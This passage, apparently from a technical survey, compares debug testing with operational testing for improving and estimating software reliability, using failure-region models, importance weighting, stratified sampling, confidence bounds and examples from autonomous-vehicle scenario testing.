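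The formulas assume disjoint failure regions, perfect fixes and a perfect oracle, as already described. They also treat the tests as independent draws from a fixed profile, although real debug testers learn from one test what to try next. Relaxing these assumptions could favour either method. If an oracle recognises only a fraction c of failures, the survival chance for debug testing becomes (1 − cd)^T. An imperfect oracle may weaken operational testing more, because its larger number of tests usually requires an automatic oracle. The assumption of perfect fixes favours whichever method leads to more repairs, because in practice each repair can break something else. A debug tester who knows which subdomain a failure came from may also repair the program only for that subdomain and leave the rest of the failure region in place.

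Equal numbers of tests need not cost the same. If the budget buys T_D debug tests or T_R operational tests, and q and d are both small, debug testing removes a single region more reliably when

d × T_D > q × T_R.

If a person must devise each debug test while a machine generates operational tests at a fiftieth of the cost, the debug tests must be more than 50 times as likely to hit the region to justify their higher cost. Checking the operational tests' outputs by hand could easily remove this price advantage. The model also leaves out the cost of repairs, which can differ greatly between the two methods.

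### Many repairs and little improvement

In one example, a program has one large failure region, with q = 0.01, and a hundred tiny ones, with q = 10⁻⁶ each. A debug test hits any given region, large or tiny, with probability d = 0.001. The program starts with θ = 0.0101, and each tester runs 300 tests.

| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding some failure | almost 1 | 0.95 |
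| Average number of regions removed | 26 | 1 |
| Chance of removing the large region | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Expected θ after repair | 0.0075 | 0.0006 |

The debug tester finds far more bugs to repair, but the operational tester leaves a program that fails less than a tenth as often. Debug testing usually does worse than its average of 0.0075, which combines two very different outcomes. In about three campaigns out of four, the large region survives and the repairs lower θ only from 0.0101 to about 0.01007, a difference users would not notice.

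Frankl and colleagues call this situation, in which debug tests find many regions with negligible failure rates and rarely hit the one that matters, the "debugger's nightmare". The tester would not see this in the records, since failures keep appearing and engineers keep fixing them. To recognise the problem, the tester needs some idea of how often users would meet each failure. Even a rough one would help here, because the large region causes ten thousand times as many failures in use as any other.

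The disadvantage disappears if testing continues long enough. After about 4,600 tests, both methods leave an expected θ of 0.0001. By then the operational tester has almost certainly removed the large region but has found hardly any of the tiny ones. The debug tester keeps removing regions of both kinds at the same pace. After 10,000 tests, the expected θ is about 0.0000005 for debug testing and still 0.0001 for operational testing.

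Operational testing limits how much any one region can contribute to the expected θ, whereas debug testing does not. After T operational tests, a region's expected contribution is q(1 − q)^T, which is greatest when q = 1/(T + 1) and is then just below 0.37/T. Larger regions contribute less than this because they are more likely to be hit, and smaller ones because they do less harm if they survive. For 300 tests the limit is about 0.0012 per region. Under debug testing, a region with d = 0 survives any number of tests and contributes all of q.

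### Testing every function equally

Many debug methods require a fixed number of tests from every subdomain, such as ten for each function in the specification. Frankl and colleagues model these methods separately. If one test from subdomain i has probability dⁱ of hitting a region (i is a label, not a power), and the tester draws Tᵢ tests from each subdomain i, the region survives with probability Π (1 − dⁱ)^Tᵢ. If every input in some subdomain belongs to the region, testing is certain to find it.

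Suppose the tester divides the tests equally among n subdomains and chooses inputs within each as users do. Debug testing is then more likely than operational testing to find a region that lies wholly inside one subdomain if users send less than 1/n of their demands to that subdomain, and less likely if they send more.

For example, a program might have 100 functions, two of which contain failures. The first accounts for 0.1% of use and fails half the time, so its region has q = 0.0005. The second accounts for 20% of use and fails once in 100 demands, so its region has q = 0.002. A debug tester who runs 1,000 tests, ten on each function, has a 99.9% chance of finding the failures in the first function but only about a 10% chance of finding those in the second. An operational tester who runs the same number of tests has chances of 39% and 86%. The expected θ falls from 0.0025 to 0.0018 with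 debug testing and to 0.0006 with operational testing.

Equal coverage therefore gives the tester an advantage in the parts of a program that users seldom run. A failure region there cannot have a high failure rate, because that rate cannot exceed the function's share of use. This is a good argument against relying on equal coverage alone to improve average reliability. The argument is much weaker if the rare function is an emergency shutdown, because the model treats all failures as equally serious.

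When a method draws a fixed number of tests from each subdomain, whether one region is found can also depend on whether others are. If two regions both lie entirely within one subdomain, and the method requires one test there, that test can find at most one of them. A large region spread thinly over many subdomains may go undetected while the tests keep finding small, concentrated ones.

### Where to aim a fixed amount of detection

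Debug tests usually fail more often than operational tests, so comparing them directly mixes up how many failures a method finds with which ones it finds. Frankl and colleagues separate the two effects by fixing the total detection rate, Σ dᵢ = K. Every method then has the same chance of finding a failure on its first test, and the methods differ only in how they divide K among the regions.

Suppose a tester moves a small amount ε of detection rate from region 1 to region 2. The contribution of these two regions to the expected θ becomes

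q₁(1 − d₁ + ε)^T + q₂(1 − d₂ − ε)^T.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero shows that the move lowers the expected θ if

q₁(1 − d₁)^(T − 1) < q₂(1 − d₂)^(T − 1).

Each side is the region's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the other T − 1 tests all miss it. Extra detection therefore helps most in a region that has a high failure rate and that the other tests are likely to miss. Under the best division of detection, the two sides are equal for any two regions that receive some.

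If the tester can run only one test, the survival factors are all 1, and all of K should go to the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, a large region becomes almost certain to be hit, so it helps to move some detection to smaller ones. As the number of tests increases without limit, the best division approaches equal shares. It never helps to give a region a higher detection rate than another region with a higher failure rate.

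Two regions with failure rates of 0.01 and 0.001 show how much the number of tests matters. The total detection rate is 0.011, the same as in operational testing.

| How the tester divides 0.011 | Large region | Small region | Expected θ after 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the large region | 0.011 | 0 | 0.0043 | 0.0010 |
| As in operational use | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.00037 |
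| Equal shares | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.0063 | 0.000044 |
| Best division for 1,000 tests | 0.0066 | 0.0044 | 0.0058 | 0.000025 |

Ignoring the small region completely is the best plan for up to about 200 tests but the worst of the four after 1,000. Operational testing is close to the best after 100 tests, but after 1,000 it leaves a θ more than fourteen times the lowest achievable, because most of its detection rate still goes to a region that it has almost certainly removed.

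If all the regions have the same failure rate, operational testing divides its total in the best possible way, because it gives them equal shares. In every other case, some other division is better in principle, but finding it would require knowing the failure rates of undiscovered regions. The more limited advice that Frankl and colleagues draw from the mathematics is that a debug tester with few tests should use only methods that concentrate on the most important regions.

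### Finding fewer failures but leaving a better program

Frankl and colleagues also looked for a case where operational testing is more likely to find a failure but debug testing leaves the better program. In their example, each of 20 failure regions has its own subdomain. One region has a failure rate of 0.001 and a detection rate of 0.05 for each test in its subdomain. Each of the other 19 has a failure rate of 0.0001 and a detection rate of 0.00001. The tester runs 400 tests, with 20 in each subdomain under debug testing.

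Operational testing finds some failure with probability 0.69, compared with 0.64 for debug testing. But debug testing lowers the expected θ more, from 0.0029 to 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 after operational testing. When a debug test fails, it almost always exposes the most important region, while a failure in an operational test often exposes one of the small ones.

Debug testing loses its advantage after about 1,318 tests, when the expected θ is 0.00193 under both methods. By 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the expected θ to 0.0007, and on average only seven regions remain. Debug testing is still at about 0.0019 because it has removed the large region but found almost none of the others.

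This example needs carefully chosen numbers and produces a difference of about 10%, whereas the opposite result was easy to produce, with a difference of more than a factor of ten. Frankl and colleagues infer that the chance of finding a failure is more likely to mislead debug testers than operational testers. They don't claim to have proved this, since a more natural example in favour of debug testing may exist. Their numbers also make the debug tester extremely poor at finding 19 of the 20 regions, so the late advantage of operational testing is no more general than the early advantage of debug testing.

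Which method leaves the better program can change more than once during testing. Suppose a program has large, medium and small regions, with failure rates a factor of ten apart, and debug testing is better than operational testing at finding the large and small regions but worse at finding the medium ones. Debug testing may then be ahead at first, fall behind while the medium regions matter most, and move ahead again once they are gone. The tester would not know when to switch methods, because that depends on which regions are still in the program.

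### Averages and targets

A customer may care less about the expected θ than about whether the program meets a particular requirement. Testing methods can rank differently on these two criteria, as Frankl and colleagues show with a program that has six failure regions. One region has a failure rate of 0.01 and each of the other five has a failure rate of 0.001, so θ starts at 0.015. To meet a requirement that θ be no more than 0.01, testers must find either the large region or all five small ones.

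Each method has six tests. The debug tester draws one from each of six subdomains, each containing one region. In every debug scenario, the test for the large region finds it with probability 0.01, the same probability as for a single operational test. The scenarios differ only in how well the tester can find the small regions.

| Method | Detection rates of the small regions | Expected θ | Chance of finding some failure | Chance of meeting the requirement |
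|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 0.001 | 0.0144 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| Debug-1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 |
| Debug-2 | 0.7 | 0.0114 | 0.998 | 0.176 |
| Debug-3 | 0.5 | 0.0124 | 0.969 | 0.041 |
| Debug-4 | 1 for four, 0.01 for one | 0.0109 | 1 | 0.020 |

(The archived manuscript prints an expected θ of 0.0010 for Debug-1. The detection rates give 0.0099, because this tester always removes the five small regions but misses the large one 99% of the time.)

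The Debug-3 tester has very good judgement. Half of the inputs in each small subdomain fail, so a test there is 500 times as likely as an operational test to hit the failure region. This tester finds some failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for the operational tester, and also achieves a better average θ. But the operational tester is more likely to meet the requirement, because the debug tester has only a 1 in 32 chance of finding all five small regions, and it has one chance to find the large region where the operational tester has six.

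A small gap in the tester's knowledge can also make the program much less likely to meet the requirement. In Debug-4, the tester is certain to find four of the small regions, but the fifth has a detection rate of 0.01. The average θ is better than in Debug-3, but the chance of meeting the requirement falls to 2%.

These results depend heavily on the exact requirement. If it were 0.012 instead of 0.01, finding any three small regions would be enough, so debug-3 would succeed about half the time, while operational testing would stay near 6%. Frankl and colleagues describe the example as somewhat contrived, but it shows that the average θ does not determine which method is more likely to meet a requirement. It also shows that neither the tester's skill nor the number of failures found is a safe substitute for calculating that probability.

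### When nobody knows which faults a program has

The examples so far begin with a known set of failure regions. In practice, testers choose a method without knowing what is wrong with their program, and a method that suits one program may fail badly on another. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) therefore considers all the programs that a development team might have produced from the same specification. Each possible failure region is present with some probability p, independently of the others.

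If there are nᵢ possible regions of type i, and debug testing detects every region at the same rate d, the average θ over all these programs after t tests is

debug testing: E(θ) = Σ nᵢpᵢqᵢ(1 − d)^t

operational testing: E(θ) = Σ nᵢpᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^t.

The main example has ten possible large regions, each present with probability 0.1 and with a failure rate of 0.002, and 20 possible small regions, each present with probability 0.9 and with a failure rate of 0.00002. Every region has a detection rate of 0.000135 in debug testing. A debug test is therefore about seven times as likely as an operational test to hit a given small region, but about a fifteenth as likely to hit a given large one.

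| Tests | Average θ, operational | Average θ, debug | Programs with a large region left, operational | Programs with a large region left, debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.000306 | 0.000782 | fewer than 1 in 10 million | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.000259 | 0.000259 | practically none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.000186 | 0.0000285 | practically none | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests the averages are equal, but the programs are very different. Operational testing has removed the large regions from almost every program and left most of the small ones. Debug testing has reduced both kinds evenly, so about one program in ten still has a large region. Such a program fails on at least one demand in 500, which is not much better than the average before testing.

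After 32,768 tests, average θ is more than six times better with debug testing. In the same model, about 80% of the debug-tested programs have no failure regions left, while almost every operationally tested program still has several small ones. But about one in 80 debug-tested programs still contains a large region, and these few account for most of the average θ that remains after debug testing. A company that sells many different programs might accept this risk for the better average, but a regulator who has to approve a single protection system would have good reason not to.

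Debug testing has both the better average and the greater risk because the model assumes that debug tests are good at finding small regions and poor at finding large ones. If d were higher than the failure rate of every possible region, debug testing would be better on every program and would leave fewer bad ones. Pizza and Strigini doubt that a constant detection rate, or any other pattern, is typical across industry. They expect real detection rates to vary widely, sometimes rising with the failure rate and sometimes falling.

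### A tester who knows every possible mistake

Pizza and Strigini also consider an ideal debug tester, who knows exactly where every possible failure region lies and tests each location once. The tester does not know which regions are present or how often users would reach them. In their example there are 52 possible regions, so the program is perfect after 52 tests. Ten of the regions have a failure rate of 0.08 and a 10% chance of being present, and the other 42 have a failure rate of 0.001 and a 50% chance.

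Before that point, even the ideal tester may do worse than an operational tester. The first debug test finds a failure with probability 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the first operational test, but on average the operational test reduces θ more than three times as much. After 40 tests, the average θ is 0.023 for both, but 21% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region, compared with 3.5% of the operationally tested ones. After 48 tests, debug testing gives the lower average θ (0.0078 against 0.021) but still leaves more programs with a large region (6.1% against 1.9%).

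If this tester knew enough about the users to identify the ten potentially large regions and tested those first, ten tests would remove them all and reduce the average θ to 0.021, compared with about 0.056 after ten operational tests. Knowing where programs fail is therefore less useful than it seems unless the tester also knows which failures matter in use.

The example is deliberately small because many regions would require too much computation. With a realistic number of possible mistakes, a debug tester could never test every location, so the early part of the comparison is more relevant than the perfect program at the end. The assumption of perfect knowledge is also less believable then.

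### Teams that make several mistakes together

Mistakes may not be independent, since a programmer who misunderstands one requirement may make several related errors. Pizza and Strigini test the effect by changing how the large regions in their main example are distributed among programs. In the extreme version, 10% of programs contain all ten large regions and the rest contain none. The average θ is the same as in the main example at every stage, for both methods.

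After 8,192 debug tests, the share of programs with at least two large regions left is 4.1% if mistakes are independent and 8.9% in the extreme version. With operational testing, the share is negligible in both cases, because every large region is easy to find, however many a program has. Debug testing that is poor at finding one large region is poor at finding all ten, so the worst programs take longer to improve.

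Pizza and Strigini conjecture from a few examples that operational testing is better at eliminating very unreliable programs, even in many situations where other methods produce a better average. They think this would be false only if debug testing were consistently better at finding every possible failure region. The 0.37/T limit gives the conjecture some support within the model, because a large failure region is very unlikely to survive many operational tests. It gives no support if the operational profile is wrong, because the tester may then hardly ever select inputs from a region that users often reach.

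### Using both methods

These models allow a tester to use both methods. Frankl and colleagues suggest using different kinds of testing in different phases, and Pizza and Strigini's main example shows how much this could achieve. If a tester runs *a* operational tests and *b* debug tests, a region survives with probability (1 − *q*)^*a* (1 − *d*)^*b*.

Suppose the tester divides the 16,384 tests into 4,096 operational tests and 12,288 debug tests. Each method alone leaves an average θ of 0.000259. Together they leave about 0.000063, roughly a quarter as much, and only about one program in 19,000 still has a large region. The operational tests remove the large regions, and the debug tests reach small ones that operational testing would take far longer to find. The order makes no difference to the finished program in the model, but in practice it is useful to finish with operational tests because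 they can also measure the reliability of the repaired version.

The best proportions depend on failure rates and detection rates that the tester does not know. Experience with earlier programs could supply estimates, but Pizza and Strigini warn against judging a tester or a method on a small sample. A test may find nothing in one program but expose a mistake that many similar programs contain. A tester who finds every mistake in one program may have been lucky in which ones its developers made. The detection rates in the formulas are averages over programs, so estimating them takes results from many programs and some measure of how often users would have met each failure.

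## Methods that turn failure-seeking tests into estimates

A tester who deliberately looks for failures can still estimate θ if they know the chance of choosing each input. Opinion pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and then give each of their answers less weight. Zhao accepts that one campaign can both search for failures and assess reliability if the estimate corrects for the difference between the test profile and the operational profile.

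### Importance weighting

Suppose the tester draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ independently from the test profile V. If every failure counts as 1, their average estimates δ, the failure rate in debug tests. In importance weighting, a failure on input x counts as Q(x)/V(x) instead:

estimate of θ = (1/n) Σ φ(xⱼ) Q(xⱼ)/V(xⱼ).

A failure on an input that the tester chooses ten times as often as users do therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. Since the tester picks x with probability V(x), the average value of one term is

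Σ V(x) φ(x) Q(x)/V(x) = Σ Q(x)φ(x) = θ.

V cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many campaigns equals θ. This requires V(x) to be positive for every failing input that users might send, because reweighting can't account for inputs the tester never selects. Testers don't know which inputs fail, so in practice they need V to be positive wherever Q is.

Weighting the failures found in debug testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for an estimate. Program 2 from the comparison of debug failure rates fails on one in 90 requests of kind C and on nothing else. C makes up 0.1% of use and 90% of the debug tests, so each failure counts as 1/900 of a failure. In 1,000 debug tests the tester can expect ten failures, which give the correct estimate of 0.000011. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated campaigns, is about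 0.0000035. An operational tester would need about 900,000 tests to get the same standard error.

The method can also go badly wrong. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Σ φ(x) Q(x)²/V(x) − θ²],

and because V(x) is in the denominator, failing inputs that the tester rarely selects can make the error very large. Program 1 always fails on requests of kind A, which make up 90% of use but only 1% of the debug tests. In 1,000 tests, about ten failures occur and each counts as 90. The estimate averages 0.9, as it should, but its standard error is 0.28, compared with less than 0.01 for 1,000 operational tests. A tester who happened to draw 12 requests of kind A would put θ at 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. Dividing by the total weight of all the tests, instead of by n, keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 at the price of a small bias.

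A tester can tell that an impossible answer is wrong, but other errors are harder to notice. Suppose instead that Program 2 has a second failure region, among the A requests, with a failure rate of 0.001. Now θ is about 0.00101, but 1,000 debug tests have only a 1.1% chance of hitting the new region. In the other 99% of campaigns, the estimate stays near 0.000011, about 90 times too low. The tester calculates the standard error from the same results, so it stays near 0.0000035 and doesn't reveal the error. In the rare campaign that does hit the region, a single failure there adds 0.09 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, but almost no single campaign gives a value close to θ.

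A tester can limit this danger by drawing about half of the tests from the operational profile and half from a profile based on the hunch. No weight can then exceed 2, so if θ is small, the standard error is at most about 1.4 times that of purely operational testing, even if the hunch is wrong. In the example, the chance of hitting the region among the A requests rises from 1.1% to about 40%.

The theoretical ideal is to choose only failing inputs, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Every test would then fail and give an estimate of exactly θ, so the variance would be zero. Doing this would require already knowing θ, but the ideal shows that tests chosen for estimation should aim at failures that users often meet, which are not necessarily the easiest to provoke.

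All this assumes that Q is known. If the tester uses a mistaken profile Q′ in the weights, the estimate converges to θ′ instead of θ, and the earlier bound on the difference between the two applies. A mistake about V also distorts the estimate. If the tester believes that an input generator produces some kind of request twice as often as it does, failures on those requests count half as much as they should.

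### Stratified estimation

Testers can seldom give probabilities to individual inputs. Stratified estimation asks for less. The tester divides demands into kinds, called strata, decides how many tests nᵢ each kind will receive, and draws the tests within each kind as users would. If kᵢ of the nᵢ tests fail and kind i makes up a share Pᵢ of use, then

estimate of θ = Σ Pᵢ kᵢ/nᵢ.

Each kᵢ/nᵢ is an unbiased estimate of θᵢ, the failure probability within kind i. Since θ = Σ Pᵢθᵢ, the overall estimate Σ Pᵢkᵢ/nᵢ is also unbiased, and its variance is Σ Pᵢ² θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/nᵢ.

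Suppose that users send 95% of their requests to function A and 5% to function B, and that a debug tester concentrates on B.

| Function | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.95 points |
| B | 5% | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.50 points |

The raw failure rate is 41 out of 500, or 8.2%, while the weighted estimate is 1.45%. Weighting removes the bias, but the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from A. With no failures in A, the estimate would have been 0.5%, and with two it would have been 2.4%. The tester used 400 tests to measure B accurately, although B accounts for only about a third of the estimate.

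For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)). If the observed failure rates are correct, this means 431 tests of A and 69 of B.

| How the tester chooses 500 tests | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 of A, 400 of B | 0.95 points |
| 475 of A, 25 of B (in proportion to use) | 0.53 points |
| 431 of A, 69 of B (best division) | 0.49 points |
| All at random from the operational profile | 0.53 points |

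Concentrating on B measured θ poorly, though it may have been an excellent way to find bugs. The best division roughly halves the debug tester's error, but simple operational testing does almost as well without strata or prior knowledge of failure rates.

(Littlewood and Strigini state the allocation rule with the variance θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) in place of its square root. This would give 338 tests to A and 162 to B, with a standard error of 0.53 points, so it would be no better than testing in proportion to use. They also recommend running more tests of a kind when each one costs more. The formula implies fewer, because the best number is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost.)

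Concentrating tests on a suspect kind of demand helps more when that kind is rare but causes most of the failures. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, only one kind of demand ever causes failures. It makes up 1% of use and causes a failure 10% of the time, so θ is 0.001. If a tester runs 1,000 tests in proportion to use, ten go to this kind, with a 35% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of two or more. If 100 of the tests go to it instead, there is a 90% chance of 6 to 15 failures, which would put the estimate of θ between 0.0006 and 0.0015. The remaining 900 tests still cover the other 99% of use almost as well, so the tester would lose little if the suspicion about this kind of demand were wrong.

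Littlewood and Strigini warn that acting on other wrong suspicions can do more harm than good, and that research has found many accepted signs of a high-risk module to be misleading. For highly reliable software, they think biasing the profile usually works in practice only when it is done because failures in some kinds of use are more serious. A spacecraft, for example, may have a mission phase in which a wrong manoeuvre is irrecoverable. The right procedure is then to set a stricter requirement for that phase, which automatically increases the number of tests it needs.

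### Recorded use and adaptive testing

Stratification can also reduce the work of checking results. *Estimation of Software Reliability by Stratified Sampling* (Podgurski et al., 1999) starts from executions captured in operational use. A clustering algorithm groups the executions by what the program did internally, and people check a sample from each group for failures. The share of executions in each group gives Pᵢ directly, so nobody has to guess the profile. The experiments suggested that this could considerably reduce the effort of estimating reliability.

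The method saves checks only if failures are concentrated in a few groups. If they are spread evenly, the estimate is still unbiased but takes about as many checks as a simple random sample. The captured executions must also resemble future use, which is doubtful for a new product or for one whose users are about to change.

RELAI (reliability assessment and improvement) testing, which Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced in 2016, adapts the choice of tests to the results so far. It attempts to assess and improve reliability in the same testing campaign. Engineers fix the failures that appear, while the technique keeps a running estimate of the program's reliability. It also quantifies the effect of knowing the operational profile only partly. In its inventors' experiments on four applications, RELAI outperformed both techniques meant only to improve reliability and techniques meant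 only to assess it.

Importance weighting can still work when the test profile adapts to earlier results. A rule uses those results to calculate Vⱼ, the profile for test j. A failure on that test counts as Q(xⱼ)/Vⱼ(xⱼ), and a pass counts as zero. The expected score is θ whatever the earlier results were, provided that Vⱼ is positive wherever Q is. Testers must use the rule to set Vⱼ before drawing test j, and they must record it. Fixing faults remains a separate difficulty, as in ordinary operational testing.

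### Estimating from the failure regions already found

Another method uses failure regions as data. In *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing*, Mitchell (2001) proposes operational testing early, when failures appear quickly, and debug testing later, when it finds the remaining failures faster. Ordinary reliability-growth models cannot use the debug-testing results because they rely on the times between failures under operational testing. Mitchell's model instead uses the failure rate q of each region found and repaired, whichever kind of test exposed it. It fits a distribution to these rates, ranked by size, and from it estimates the program's reliability.

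Failure rates are statistically preferable to waiting times because a single waiting time is very weak evidence about q. A region with q = 0.001 takes an average of 1,000 operational tests to appear, but it has a 10% chance of appearing within the first 105 and a 5% chance of not appearing within the first 2,995. In Mitchell's experiments, the new model gave estimates at least as good as those of existing models under operational testing, and it needed fewer tests. Li, Zhang and Lu (2010) later extended the model and found that the failure rates tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few regions are far larger than the rest.

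The hard part is finding q after a repair. Mitchell considers estimates from the engineers who did the debugging, and a technique that estimates how often the faulty code runs, how often it corrupts the program's state, and how often the corruption reaches the output. Both require some knowledge of the operational profile. The model must also extrapolate from the regions found to those that remain. If the debug tests systematically avoid one large region, the rates of the repaired regions may give no indication of it.

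### Bounds when the profiles differ

A tester may want only a safe upper limit on θ. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a way to calculate one for systems that act on demand, such as protection systems, when the mix of demand classes in testing differs from the mix in use.

The simplest bound of this type, for a campaign with no failures, takes only a few steps to derive. Let class i have a share Pᵢ of use, a failure probability θᵢ and nᵢ clean tests. The chance of seeing no failures is Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Values that make this chance less than 5% are ruled out at 95% confidence, which leaves only those for which Σ nᵢθᵢ is at most about 3. Within that limit, Σ Pᵢθᵢ is largest when all the failures lie in the class with the highest ratio of use to tests. With n tests in total,

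θ ≤ (3/n) × the largest value of Pᵢ/(nᵢ/n).

This bound is the usual 3/n multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of tests. Suppose a program passes 3,000 tests, 2,970 from class A and 30 from class B, but B makes up 5% of use. B received only 1% of the tests, so the ratio is 5 and the upper limit on θ is about 0.005 instead of 0.001. The bound based on total variation distance would be 0.041, and no amount of further testing could bring it below 0.04. The new bound is lower and keeps falling as testing continues because it uses the number of tests each class received. It assumes that the tests within each class resemble use. If testers know only that B's share of use is at most 10%, they can use 10% and claim a limit of 0.01.

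The worst mismatch is always at least 1 because both sets of shares add up to 100%, so any departure from the operational profile weakens this bound. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion to leave the profile unbiased when developers expect very high reliability and acceptance depends on a test campaign without failures.

Failure-free stress tests could support a stronger reliability claim than the same number of failure-free operational tests if testers knew how much more likely a failure is under stress. If it were at least ten times as likely, 300 failure-free stress tests would support the same upper limit on the operational failure probability as 3,000 failure-free operational tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this factor is usually unknown, so testers can't tell how much stress testing strengthens the claim.

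In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) adjusts a worst-case reliability bound according to how much more or less often each segment of code runs under the new profile. In some cases, he can derive a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of profile. It is much easier for developers to measure how often each segment runs than to assign a probability to every input. It is less clear how the calculation should treat a case the programmer forgot to handle, because no segment contains the mistake.

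### Scenario tests of autonomous vehicles

Tests of autonomous vehicles often lack the information that these methods need. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing these vehicles. Mile-based testing accumulates ordinary driving, on roads or in simulation, and is essentially operational testing. Because serious failures are rare, demonstrating safety this way would take millions or billions of miles. The industry therefore prefers scenario-based testing, in which engineers create dangerous situations, usually in a simulator.

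A logical scenario describes a type of situation by giving ranges for variables such as speed, position and weather, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each. Logical scenarios can serve as strata. If Pᵢ is the frequency of logical scenario i on the road and θᵢ is its failure probability, Σ Pᵢθᵢ is the probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario.

In practice, both numbers are hard to obtain. Engineers often decide when to stop testing by how much of the range of scenarios they have covered, but even full coverage leaves the probability of a crash unknown. The frequencies Pᵢ must come from road data, and they change with new routes and roadworks. Within a logical scenario, an optimisation algorithm usually picks concrete cases predicted to be difficult, so the share that fail is not θᵢ. Importance weighting can correct for this if the algorithm's sampling distribution is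 known or can be approximated, and some studies have used it. But most of these studies cover particular scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues found that statistical work on the vehicle's whole range of intended conditions relies mainly on miles driven or disengagements, when a human takes over.

A simulator adds another possible mismatch, because a vehicle may fail in simulation but not on the road, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues propose testing whether the two failure rates agree closely enough, and illustrate the test with invented figures for near misses. A road sample gives 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, or 3.4%, and a simulator gives 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes.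 A run of 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate.

That narrow interval accounts only for sampling error inside the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are the only direct evidence in the example about real driving. Alone, they give an interval of roughly 1.8% to 5%, about eleven times as wide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that for rare events such as crashes, a small road sample will usually contain no failures, so agreement with the simulator would mean little. Trust in the simulator must then come partly from evidence about its physical models and how well its developers built it.

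### Why free searches cannot usually be reweighted

An optimisation algorithm is at least a program that someone can examine, but a person who searches freely for failures follows no stated V. Experienced testers may try an odd input because it reminds them of an old bug, without knowing whether their chance of choosing it was one in a hundred or one in a million. The weight Q(x)/V(x) would differ by a factor of 10,000 between the two. Other failing inputs would never occur to them, so V is zero for those inputs.

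The tester's profile also changes with each result. After a failure, a tester often tries close variants to understand it, so fifty recorded failures may all come from one failure region. After a success, they may try something else, or stop once the search has found enough. An adaptive rule can allow for its own changes because it calculates the probabilities Vⱼ before every draw, but nobody can reconstruct a human tester's probabilities from a list of the inputs they tried.

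Automated search can have the same problem even when every step is recorded. Many programs search by making small changes to inputs that have come close to causing a failure. At each step, they can reach only inputs close to the current ones, so Vⱼ is zero for almost every input that users send. The probabilities are known, but they don't meet the condition that makes the estimate unbiased.

A free search can still give a lower limit on θ. If the failing inputs it found make up 0.2% of users' demands, θ is at least 0.002 and could be far higher. The failures can also suggest strata for a new campaign, in which the tester draws a fresh random sample from each suspicious kind of demand and another from the remaining demands. The tester then estimates θ from these samples alone, using the search only to help decide how many tests each kind receives.

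## Controlled experiments on conventional programs

In the models, the choice between debug and operational testing depends on how large a program's failure regions are and how often each kind of test hits them. An experimenter can measure both by running a program with known faults on a pool of inputs and recording which faults each input exposes. A computer can then simulate many test campaigns, delete the faults each one finds, and calculate θ for the repaired program.

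Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues (2017) note in *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement* that many studies assess coverage testing but only a few judge it by delivered reliability.

### Coverage and reliability targets

Frankl and Deng (2000), in *Comparison of delivered reliability of branch, data flow and operational testing*, compared operational testing with two kinds of coverage testing. Branch testing requires tests to exercise every outcome of every decision in the code. Data-flow testing requires tests to exercise paths from where the program sets a value to where it uses that value. The study used a C program of about 10,000 lines, with faults that its professional programmers had made by accident.

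The repaired program was more likely to meet a high reliability target as coverage rose. But according to Bertolino and colleagues' summary, very high targets would have required extremely large sets of tests, and the improvement may not have been worth the effort. The number of tests also grows quickly in the model. If each test has a 0.001 probability of hitting a failure region, it takes about 2,300 tests to have a 90% chance of removing that region, and about 4,600 to have a 99% chance. Meeting a strict target may require removing several such regions.

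Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, examined how operational testing performs under different conditions and proposed a combined approach for reaching high reliability. According to Bertolino and colleagues, they argue that a combination should expose both the failure regions that users meet most often and as many regions as possible. Their approach achieved better reliability in probability calculations and simulation, but these methods assume the sizes and detection rates of failure regions and can't show that real programs have them.

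### Adding coverage to the operational profile

Bertolino and colleagues tried combining operational testing with code coverage on real code. Their technique, covrel, begins with operational testing, then adjusts how many tests each function of the program receives and chooses tests within each function that run the least-exercised code.

After each round of testing, covrel multiplies each function's share of use by the fraction of its tests that failed, then divides by the sum of these products over all functions. The result, *c*, is the function's share of the unreliability observed in that round. The function's share of the next round's tests is the average of its previous share and 1 − *c*, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1.

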